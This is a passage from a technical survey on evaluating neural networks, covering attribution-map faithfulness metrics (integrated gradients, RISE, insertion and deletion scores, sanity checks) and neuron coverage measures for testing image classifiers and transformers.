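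The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Testers can use this to check the calculation, because programs approximate the integral by averaging over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. If the total is further off, the tester should use more points.

The method is designed to satisfy two axioms. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if an input differs from the baseline in just one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom in the example above. Completeness guarantees sensitivity, since the only feature that changed must account for the whole difference in output.

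The implementation-invariance axiom requires identical maps for any two networks that give the same output for every input. For example, these two formulas always agree:

ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

At *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives *x*₁ a score of 1.5 and *x*₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers, gives different scores in the two networks, so its scores depend partly on how the network is written.

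The axioms still leave room for choice. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁, the smaller input. Another method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline also affects the scores. With a black baseline, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit, even if the network uses them to detect dark spots.

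### Explaining a network with random masks

Integrated gradients needs the network's gradients. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a method that needs only inputs and outputs. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the network's confidence each time. A pixel's score is its average visibility, weighted by confidence:

*S*(pixel) = Σ (confidence with mask *k* × visibility of the pixel in mask *k*) / (number of masks × average visibility)

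RISE gives a pixel a high score if the network's confidence tends to be high when that pixel is visible. To make each mask, it hides or shows each cell of a 7-by-7 grid with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. It uses a grid because hiding individual pixels at random would produce speckled images that can confuse the network. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per image for ResNet-50. In a photograph of several sheep, the map of pixel scores showed that the network had mistaken the black sheep for a cow.

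### Insertion and deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced the most common scores for such maps. To calculate a deletion score, a program

1. runs the network on the image and records its confidence in the predicted class;
2. replaces the pixels with the highest scores on the map with plain grey and records the confidence again;
3. repeats this with the next-highest pixels until the whole image is grey;
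4. plots confidence against the share of pixels removed, and takes the area under the curve.

For the deletion score, a good map makes confidence fall quickly, so the area is small. For the insertion score, the program instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the highest-scored pixels first and again takes the area, which should now be large. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blur because an oval patch of photograph on a plain background might look like a balloon. They don't use blur for deletion because a good network can often guess what a small blurred region contains.

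RISE was compared with three other methods on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on partly hidden images. The sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
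| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE did best on both, but it had an advantage because it builds its map by hiding pixels and measuring the model's confidence, which is nearly the same operation as the test.

### Stability and object location

Another kind of score measures whether a map stays the same when the image barely changes. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on models with known behaviour, names max-sensitivity as the usual measure. If Φ(*x*) is the map for image *x*, then

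max-sensitivity = largest ‖Φ(*z*) − Φ(*x*)‖ over all images *z* with ‖*z* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

A lower score is better, for some small distance *r*. A method that produced the same map for every image would score perfectly, so stability means little unless the map also passes a test of accuracy.

Testers can also compare the map with boxes that people have drawn around the objects. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scored pixel lies inside the box. A stricter version turns the map into a box and requires the overlap between the two boxes to be more than half of their combined area. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) report in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* that a simple blob that ignores the network passes this stricter test about 52% of the time on ImageNet. They therefore left out images in which the object fills more than half the frame.

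The bigger problem is that these tests work only if the network relies on the object. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 classifier relied partly on the letters at the edge of the X-ray. A correct map of that classifier would highlight the letters and fail the pointing game, while a map that wrongly highlighted the lungs would pass.

### A score for two things at once

A poor score may mean that the network uses evidence in a way no simple map can show, or that the explanation method produced a bad map. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experimental test that could separate these causes.

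Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show the problem with two tiny models that each have four on-off inputs:

*f*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃ + 0.4*x*₄

*f*₂ = 0.1*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ + 0.2*x*₄

Both models output 1 when every input is on. Each model is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its weights are the correct map. If a tester switches off the inputs from most to least important, *f*₁ outputs 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.25. *f*₂ outputs 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.10. Both maps are correct, but *f*₂ gets a much better deletion score because it relies on fewer inputs.

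Edin and colleagues suggest finding the best and worst scores that any order of removal could achieve on the same model and input, then reporting where the map's score falls between them. Both perfect maps then score 1. In tests on language models, using a measure where higher is better, the best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first but poor for the second.

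This correction changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods in nine of ten comparisons. On a set of news articles, for example, the Kendall correlation between raw and corrected rankings was 0.90 for methods and 0.25 for models, where 1 means the same order. Raw scores are therefore reasonably safe for choosing a method to explain one model, but a test suite usually fixes the method and compares models. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models in this way.

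The correction is hard to apply to images, because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the size of the input. Even an approximate search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. The correction also doesn't show whether a low score comes from the explanation method or the model. After correction, the best method still scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another, and Edin and colleagues could only guess that the second model broke the method's assumptions.

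### The case for naming the method

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, make a similar argument about stability. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning. Unlike max-sensitivity, this test keeps the image the same and changes the weights. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected mistakes could not explain a change in the map. The score is the overlap between the two highlighted regions, divided by their combined area.

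| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable model under one method and DenseNet201 under the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that calling a model stable is meaningless without naming the method, just as anyone claiming statistical significance has to name the test.

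They answer several objections. One is that a tester could pick the best method for the job. They reply that there is no agreed way to pick it. Another is that different methods measure different things and should be expected to disagree. They largely accept this, and argue that it is why one method cannot support a general claim.

They want journals and conferences to require results from at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. Makers of medical devices should name their attribution method when they apply for approval, and validate the device again if they change the method. Developers choosing between equally accurate networks should prefer the one whose stability depends least on the method. Benchmarks should report how much each network's score varies between methods.

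The experiment supports the general point, but it is small. It covers three networks and two closely related methods, and only the top two networks swap places, while ResNet50V2 comes last both times. It is also unclear whether a map should stay the same during fine-tuning, since the networks were improving. The advice to prefer DenseNet201 is doubtful too. Elangovan and Ting treat the three networks as equally good because all have an AUC above 0.99, but DenseNet201 misclassified 6.4% of the test images, while the other two misclassified 2.7%.

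### Images the network has never seen

If a test deletes pixels by turning them grey and the network's confidence falls, the network may have lost important evidence, or it may be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of replacement pixels matters. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the deleted pixels with zeros, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and other substitutes. The deletion ranking of the methods changed a great deal with the substitute.

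They prove that this happens even in a model that just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the weight times the pixel's value. Adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's value. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.2, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Zeroing them lowers the output by 0.6 and 0.9 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. With equal noise, the first matters three times as much. Integrated gradients is among the best possible methods when pixels are set to zero, and the plain gradient is among the best when noise is added.

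Insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings across 11 substitutes, but because of a flaw in the test. It begins with an unnatural image, and a method scores well if it quickly makes the image look normal. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Picard and colleagues also found that networks confidently recognised objects in images made entirely of substitute pixels. None of the usual substitutes removed information without making the image look unnatural.

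One way round this is to train the network on images with missing pixels. A method called ROAR deletes the highest-scored pixels from the training images and retrains the network. But each attribution method then gets its own network, and the shape of the deleted area may reveal the class. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) avoid both problems by blanking one random patch in half of the training images. They can then use the same fine-tuned network to test every method. They divide each test image into 16 patches, blank one at a time, and check whether the patches with the highest scores on the attribution map are also the ones whose removal lowers the output most.

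Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%, and the choice of substitute pixels barely affected the ranking of methods. However, if either of two patches is enough for the right answer, removing just one changes nothing, so both wrongly appear unimportant in the test.

### Scores that follow confidence

Insertion and deletion scores are areas under a curve of confidence, so they also depend on how confident the network is on the original image. Suppose one network has a confidence of 0.9 on the original image and an insertion score of 0.45, and another has 0.6 and 0.30. Both scores are half of the original confidence, so the maps may be equally good even though the first network's score is higher.

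Nourelahi and colleagues found this effect in real networks. They compared nine attribution methods on 12 image classifiers, some of them adversarially trained, which tends to make a network less confident. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and an adversarially trained one 0.56. The adversarially trained networks had better deletion scores and the ordinary ones had better insertion scores, so which group looked better depended on the measure. In one example, two versions of GoogLeNet produced similar-looking maps of a pay phone, yet one had the better deletion score and the other the better insertion score. Across networks, the rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion score was 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks whose confidence differs.

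Dividing by the confidence on the original image gives 0.5 for both networks in the example above. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) does this with the outputs before softmax. Neither version solves the problem completely. Suppose a network's outputs for two classes are 2 and 0 on the full image and 0.5 and 0 on a partly restored one. After softmax, the confidences are 0.88 and 0.62, a ratio of 0.71. Multiplying all the outputs by 4 leaves the labels unchanged but raises the ratio to 0.88. Dividing the raw outputs avoids this, since 0.5/2 and 2/8 are both 0.25. But adding 1 to every output changes that ratio to 1.5/3, or 0.5, without affecting confidence or labels.

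The patch test of Hesse and colleagues isn't affected by either trick, because it uses only the order of the drops in output.

### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map that explains a network should change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which describes two checks. In one, they randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the original. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but learned nothing useful about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

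Some methods failed, including guided backpropagation. Elangovan and Ting note that it acted much like an edge detector, regardless of what the network had learned. Its maps looked convincing because they highlighted the outlines of objects, which people expect a network to use.

The result can depend on how the tester compares the maps. Integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, only the digit's pixels can have a nonzero score, even if the weights are random. The maps from the trained and randomized networks will therefore look alike to a person, although the order and signs of the scores may be completely different. Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that it describes them correctly.

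### Changing the explanation but not the answer

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for tiny changes to an image that alter the map of pixel scores but not the model's label. The attack works like adversarial attacks on labels, except that the attacker tries to change which pixels score highest.

A function that returns the larger of two inputs shows why this is possible. With inputs of 0.501 and 0.500, it returns 0.501, and both the gradient and integrated gradients (with a baseline of zero) give all the credit to the first input. If an attacker lowers the first input to 0.499, the output drops by only 0.001, but all the credit moves to the second input. Max-sensitivity would be very high, but the maps before and after the change are both right, because the function uses only the larger input. The instability comes from the model, and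 a method that smoothed it away would be less accurate.

In other cases the problem lies in the method. Kindermans and colleagues, in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2019), added a constant to every input and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it out. For example, the model *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ outputs 1 for the inputs 0.8 and 0.1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so the first input seems more important. If we add 1 to both inputs and subtract 3 from the output, the result is still 1, but the scores become 1.8 and 2.2, so the second input seems more important. Anyone who controls how a program prepares its inputs could therefore change the explanation without changing any output. Moving the baseline from 0 to 1 restores the original scores.

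A developer can also mislead people by choosing which scores to report, without changing the model or the data. Elangovan and Ting point out that someone selling InceptionV3 could report the 0.777 from LayerCAM and leave out the 0.643 from Grad-CAM++.

### How far the benchmarks agree

Recent work has not settled on a single measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that popular measures correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one is often ranked lowest by another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

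Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is infidelity, which checks how well a map predicts the effect of random changes *I* to the input:

infidelity = average of (Σᵢ *φ*ᵢ*I*ᵢ − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *φ*ᵢ is the map's score for feature *i* and *s* is the model's output. The other two, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are mainly for text. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the tester removes the words an explanation selects, and should be high. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those words, and should be low.

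These last two can conflict. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its output if a review contains "great" or "superb", and 0.4 if it contains "cheap". Its output for a review with all three words is 1. One explanation of that output selects "great" and another selects "cheap".

| Explanation | Output without the word | Comprehensiveness | Output with only the word | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
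| "cheap" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

"Great" has the better sufficiency score, and "cheap" has the better comprehensiveness score. Both measures are valid, but they are used to test different properties of an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues argue that testers must justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. For example, a US bank that refuses a loan must tell the applicant its principal reasons.

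Insertion and deletion scores conflict in a similar way. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps got better deletion scores and more spread-out maps got better insertion scores, even when the same method produced both kinds of map.

Experimental evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. Nourelahi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.82 between their two tests of object location, but only −0.10 to 0.18 between those tests and insertion or deletion. Even so, when they averaged over ten networks, Grad-CAM and RISE were among the top three methods on all four measures. Hesse and colleagues compared their patch test with a version that skips the fine-tuning. The two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.89, but methods from the Grad-CAM family came first without fine-tuning, while a version of integrated gradients came first with it.

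Hesse and colleagues also found that the best general-purpose method scored only 0.25 on ResNet-50. A score of 1 would mean the map ranked every patch correctly. BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, scored 0.797. It adds up evidence from small patches, which suits a test that removes patches one at a time.

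## Neuron coverage: how much of the network a test set exercises

Robustness and interpretability scores both depend on which inputs the tester runs, and a fault that none of those inputs triggers goes undetected. Neuron coverage is meant to measure how thorough a set of inputs is by counting the neurons it activates.

### From lines of code to neurons

Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run at least once during testing. If a program crashes only when its input is one particular number out of four billion, random tests will almost certainly miss the crash. But a coverage report will show which lines never ran, so the programmer knows where to look.

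This doesn't work for a neural network, because every image passes through the same few lines of code. What the network does with the image depends on the weights. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input) / (all neurons)

When neuron coverage is measured for an image classifier, a "neuron" can be a whole channel of a convolutional layer. Pei and colleagues list 14,888 neurons for the classifier VGG-16, although its first layer alone outputs more than three million numbers per image.

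Pei and colleagues ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks. Code coverage was 100% every time, while neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% for ResNet-50 to 33.1% for a small network that reads handwritten digits. The neuron coverage figures depend heavily on the threshold. The researchers rescaled the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and counted only neurons above 0.75, and in a large layer few neurons come that close to the maximum. The comparison shows that code coverage is useless for networks, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is useful, because a measure can vary between test sets without being related to faults.

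Another of their experiments, on a network of 268 neurons that recognizes digits, is more informative. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, while two images of different digits had only 45.9. So coverage does respond to how varied the inputs are.

### Finer measures

Basic coverage counts a neuron as fully tested once a single input activates it. In 2018 Ma and colleagues introduced stricter measures in a tool called DeepGauge. The tester first runs the training data and records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron. For *k*-multisection coverage, the tester then cuts each neuron's range into *k* equal sections:

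*k*-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test input reaches) / (*k* × number of neurons)

Two other measures count activations outside the training range:

boundary coverage = (neurons that exceed their training maximum + neurons that fall below their training minimum) / (2 × number of neurons)

strong activation coverage = (neurons that exceed their training maximum) / (number of neurons)

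Suppose a network has two neurons, and a tester runs three inputs with *k* = 5.

| Neuron | Training range | Activations on the three inputs | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 | 1, 5, 12 | 0–2 and 4–6 |
| B | 0 to 4 | 0.5, 0.7, 3.9 | 0–0.8 and 3.2–4 |

The inputs reach four of the ten sections, so multisection coverage is 4/10. The value 12 lies outside A's range, so it reaches no section. It is the only one of four possible boundary crossings that occurs, so boundary coverage is 1/4. One of the two neurons exceeds its maximum, so strong activation coverage is 1/2. Basic coverage is 100% with a threshold of 0 and 50% with a threshold of 4. Readers therefore need to know the measure and its settings to interpret a coverage percentage.

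Some scores also cannot reach 100%. If A and B turn negative sums into zero, as the neurons of the star-and-moon network do, neither can fall below its training minimum of 0, so boundary coverage cannot exceed 2/4.

DeepGauge also includes top-*k* coverage, the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one input. Adding an input cannot lower any of these scores, so a larger test set tends to score higher whether or not it is better at finding faults.

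### How DeepXplore generates inputs

Pei and colleagues also used coverage to create new tests. DeepXplore needs two or more networks trained for the same task and a supply of unlabelled images. It

1. takes an image that all the networks assign to the same class *c*;
2. picks one network *j* at random, and a neuron *n* that no test has activated yet;
3. changes the image in small steps, following the gradient, to increase the quantity below;
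4. saves the image once the networks disagree about it, and updates the list of activated neurons.

Σ_{*k*≠*j*} *F*ₖ(*x*) − *λ*₁*F*ⱼ(*x*) + *λ*₂*a*ₙ(*x*)

Here *F*ₖ(*x*) is network *k*'s confidence in class *c*, and *a*ₙ(*x*) is the activation of neuron *n*. The first term keeps the other networks predicting class *c*, the second pushes network *j* away from predicting it, and the third activates the new neuron. The constants *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between the terms.

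The user can limit the changes to realistic ones, such as darkening the whole image or adding small black patches that look like dirt on the lens. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. Nobody has to label the images, because when two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong. But the method misses any fault that all the networks share, such as relying on the ink marks around skin lesions.

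The benefit of the coverage term is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on handwritten digits three times with the term and three times without. The term raised coverage by just over one point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argue that the remaining inputs were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between a generated image and its starting image. A higher value means that the images changed more, which doesn't show that they revealed a wider range of faults.

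### Coverage and robust networks

Programmers expect well-tested software to be more reliable, because they fix the bugs that the tests find. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a similar link in 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack to get another 75.

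Dong, Liu and colleagues measured robustness mainly with the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an image must change before the network's label does. The correlation between basic neuron coverage and this score was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Strong activation coverage had a weak positive correlation on CIFAR-10 and none on the digits. Retraining with attacked images that raised coverage more did not produce a more robust network. They suggest that this is because retraining produces an almost new network, whereas fixing a bug in a program leaves the rest of it unchanged.

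In the first comparison, all networks trained on the same data were tested on the same images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. The result is good evidence against using coverage as a robustness score, but it doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage finds more faults in a single network.

### Test sets of equal size

Earlier researchers had added attacked images to a test set, seen coverage rise, and concluded that coverage responds to faults. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) repeated this, starting with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that had a multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 attacked images raised coverage to 63.83%, but the increase came from having more images, since adding 5,000 ordinary ones raised it to 64.50%.

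In their main experiment they therefore fixed the size of each test set at 1,000 inputs. For each of nine pairs of data set and network, including two steering networks and a speech recogniser, they built 500 test sets, each mixing ordinary and attacked inputs in a random proportion. They computed the rank correlation between coverage and the share of attacked inputs for 29 combinations of network and attack. For multisection coverage, the correlation was negative in 13 combinations, not significant in nine, weakly positive in six and at least moderate (0.4 or more) in one. Strong activation coverage did best of the five neuron measures, but its correlation was at least moderate in only five of the 29 combinations.

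Even the sign of the correlation could depend on the attack. For one steering network, strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of images with blocked-out patches and −0.65 with the share with altered lighting.

The results differed again for ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues built more test sets, using only unaltered inputs, and compared coverage with the share of inputs the network got wrong. Across seven measures, 45 of the 61 correlations were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. So a positive result on attacked inputs is not evidence that coverage detects the errors a network makes in normal use.

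This second test was less sensitive than the first, however. Chen and colleagues note that many of the networks made few natural errors, so the share of errors hardly varied between test sets. The same is true even of VGG-19, which gets about 35% of ImageNet photographs wrong. Random sets of 1,000 photographs would mostly have error rates within three percentage points of 35%, while the share of attacked images in the mixed sets could be anything from 0% to 100%. It would be hard to show a strong correlation between any measure and error rates that vary so little.

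### Using coverage to find and repair faults

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested coverage as a goal for generating inputs. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), Harel-Canada's team added a term that favours higher coverage to PGD, the many-step gradient attack. This made PGD worse at finding images that fool the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues also reported that inputs with higher coverage looked less natural. Similarly, DeepXplore found fewer disagreements when it also had to raise coverage.

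Yang and colleagues replicated a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, using nine network designs and four image collections. Both studies used DeepHunter, a tool that randomly alters images, for example by rotating them, blurring them or changing their brightness, and uses coverage to guide its search. Yang and colleagues took misclassified images that raised coverage, added them to the training data in stages, and retrained the network after each stage. None of their 11 quality measures, most of which describe how the network responds to attacks, improved steadily as coverage rose.

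They then compared networks retrained on misclassified images that raised coverage with networks retrained on misclassified images that did not. The first group was not significantly better on any of the 11 measures, with *p*-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This doesn't rule out a benefit from coverage, but an engineer would want evidence of one before using the extra computation. Pei and colleagues had reported that retraining on DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by 1% to 3% compared with retraining on random or attacked images. But DeepXplore's images differed from the others in more than coverage, so the gain may have had another cause.

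Gradient attacks also caused more misclassifications than DeepHunter (*p* < 0.001). But DeepHunter found different faults. Adversarial training with gradient attacks did not protect networks against DeepHunter's images, and slightly lowered accuracy on them. This held even when Yang and colleagues limited DeepHunter to changes in pixel values, without rotation or blur. They did not test DeepHunter without coverage guidance, so its random changes alone may have been enough to find these faults.

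### Surprise adequacy

One response to these results is to stop counting neurons and measure how unusual an input looks to the network. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed this in 2019 under the name surprise adequacy. The tester records the activations in one layer for all the training data, then compares each test input with them. There are two versions:

likelihood-based surprise = −log(estimated density of the training activations at the test input's activations)

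distance-based surprise = (distance from the test input to *a*) / (distance from *a* to the nearest training example of another class)

Here *a* is the nearest training example of the class that the network predicts, and the distances are between activations. If *a* is 8 units from another class, an input 2 units from *a* scores 0.25 and one 6 units away scores 0.75. To measure a test set's surprise coverage, the tester divides the range of scores between a lower and an upper limit into sections and calculates the share of sections that the inputs reach.

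In Chen and colleagues' fixed-size experiment, the likelihood version did better than any neuron measure. Its correlation with the share of attacked inputs was at least moderate for five of the nine pairs, and above 0.9 for handwritten digits. It did poorly on the harder image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the score depends on the predicted class, which is often wrong for these images. On unaltered digits, its correlation with the share of errors was only 0.12.

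The upper limit also has a large effect. Testers are supposed to set it low enough to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a photograph of an apple in a test of traffic-sign recognition, but there is no rule for choosing it. Chen and colleagues first set it at the highest surprise value they observed, then lowered it so that about a tenth of the inputs exceeded it. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the one-step attack FGSM, the correlation fell from 0.71 to −0.86, probably because many attacked images were now above the limit and no longer counted towards any section.

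### Paths and layers

Other researchers kept structural coverage but measured combinations of neurons instead of single ones. In path coverage, a path is a chain of neurons in consecutive layers, and each neuron on it can be on or off. The star-and-moon network has three layers of 1,024 neurons, so it has about 1.07 billion paths through all three. Each path has eight possible on-off patterns, so there are about 8.6 billion patterns to track, even in this very small network. A later version, neuron path coverage, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to identify which neurons matter for a decision.

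Sign-sign coverage works on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. A test set covers a pair if switching from one of its inputs to another changes the sign of the second neuron and, in the first neuron's layer, of the first neuron only. Measuring this coverage requires comparing test inputs two at a time, which is slow for large test sets.

Neural coverage, or NLC, treats each layer as a whole. Its score is based on the covariances between the neurons in a layer, so it rises when activations are more spread out or vary together. For each layer, the tester computes

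Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ)|

Unlike the earlier measures, this score can fall when the test set grows. If a layer has one neuron and two inputs give it the values 0 and 10, the score is the variance, 25. A third input that gives it the value 5 lowers the score to 16.7. A variant called NLC+ ignores inputs that would lower the score, but its result depends on the order in which the tester adds inputs.

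Causality-aware coverage (2023) treats the connections between neurons as cause and effect. It measures the share of these connections that a tester could detect from the activations the test inputs produce.

### Coverage in transformers

Most of this research used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its blocks has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of both modules as neurons and average each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. Averaging keeps the computation manageable, but it could hide a strong activation on a single token.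 For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the other 99 has an average of 0.1.

The models were small by current standards, ranging from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to a LLaMA model with 7 billion. To test whether coverage responds to errors, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 slightly altered copies that the model still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" did. In the BERT family, strong activation coverage rose by 19.4 points with the copies the model got right and by 20.1 points with those it got wrong. Across all models and measures, the average difference was about 0.3 points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but too small to help detect errors.

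Coverage was much better at detecting a lack of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with a set of the same size made up mostly of near-copies of a few texts. BERT's boundary coverage was 49.6% on the originals and 32.3% on the near-copies. A third set had more near-copies than the originals and should have scored in between. The measures put all three sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases. In a similar test of whether the texts came from one class or two, they succeeded in 30 of 33. NLC and NLC+ caused some of the failures. Others happened because the threshold for basic coverage was so low that even the near-copies activated every neuron in BERT.

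Coverage also helped generate new tests. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to texts, such as replacing words with synonyms, and 1,589 of the altered texts fooled the model. They then used coverage to decide which ones to keep and alter again.

| Guidance | Texts that fooled the model, out of 10,000 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Basic coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
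| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The gain from basic coverage is small enough to be chance, but the three measures together found 29% more failures than random changes alone. This seems to conflict with Harel-Canada and colleagues' results, possibly because their coverage term interfered with the attack in shaping each change to the image, whereas here coverage only determined which texts to use as the next starting points. The extra running time grows quickly with model size and output length. For translation and summarisation, using all three measures added more than two hours.

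### Reading a coverage figure

The evidence supports using coverage to compare test sets of equal size on the same network, with the same measure and threshold. If one set scores much lower, it may contain many near-duplicates or lack a whole class. Coverage requires no labels, so engineers can check this before paying to label the data. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose which texts to label when the budget is too small to label them all.

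A target of 100% neuron coverage makes less sense because some neurons may be impossible to activate, like one in the toy network of Huang and colleagues. Pei and colleagues found many neurons in the fully connected layers very hard to activate, so they left those layers out when timing how long DeepXplore took to reach full coverage.

Comparing the coverage of different networks is also misleading. The 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the neurons in one of Pei and colleagues' networks and 83.6% in another, although their accuracies were similar, at 98.33% and 98.96%. The lower figure means that more of the first network's neurons stayed below the threshold, so a tester might look for more varied digits to run on it.

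## Neuron sensitivity, ablation and pruning: what single neurons do

Neuron coverage records whether a neuron became active, but not whether its activation affected the answer. To find that out, a tester can compare its activations before and after an attack, switch the neuron off, or estimate what switching it off would do.

### Neuron sensitivity

An attack can only change a network's answer by changing activations inside it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measure how much each neuron changes. They count one channel of a convolutional layer as a neuron, so its output for an image is a grid of *d* numbers. For *N* pairs of clean and attacked images,

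sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*d*) ‖*a*(*x*ᵢ) − *a*(*x*′ᵢ)‖₁

Here *a*(*x*ᵢ) is the channel's output on a clean image, *a*(*x*′ᵢ) is its output on the attacked version, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. If a channel outputs 1, 0, 2, 1 on the clean image and 1, 2, 2, 3 on the attacked one, the differences add up to 4, so the sensitivity is 4/4 = 1.

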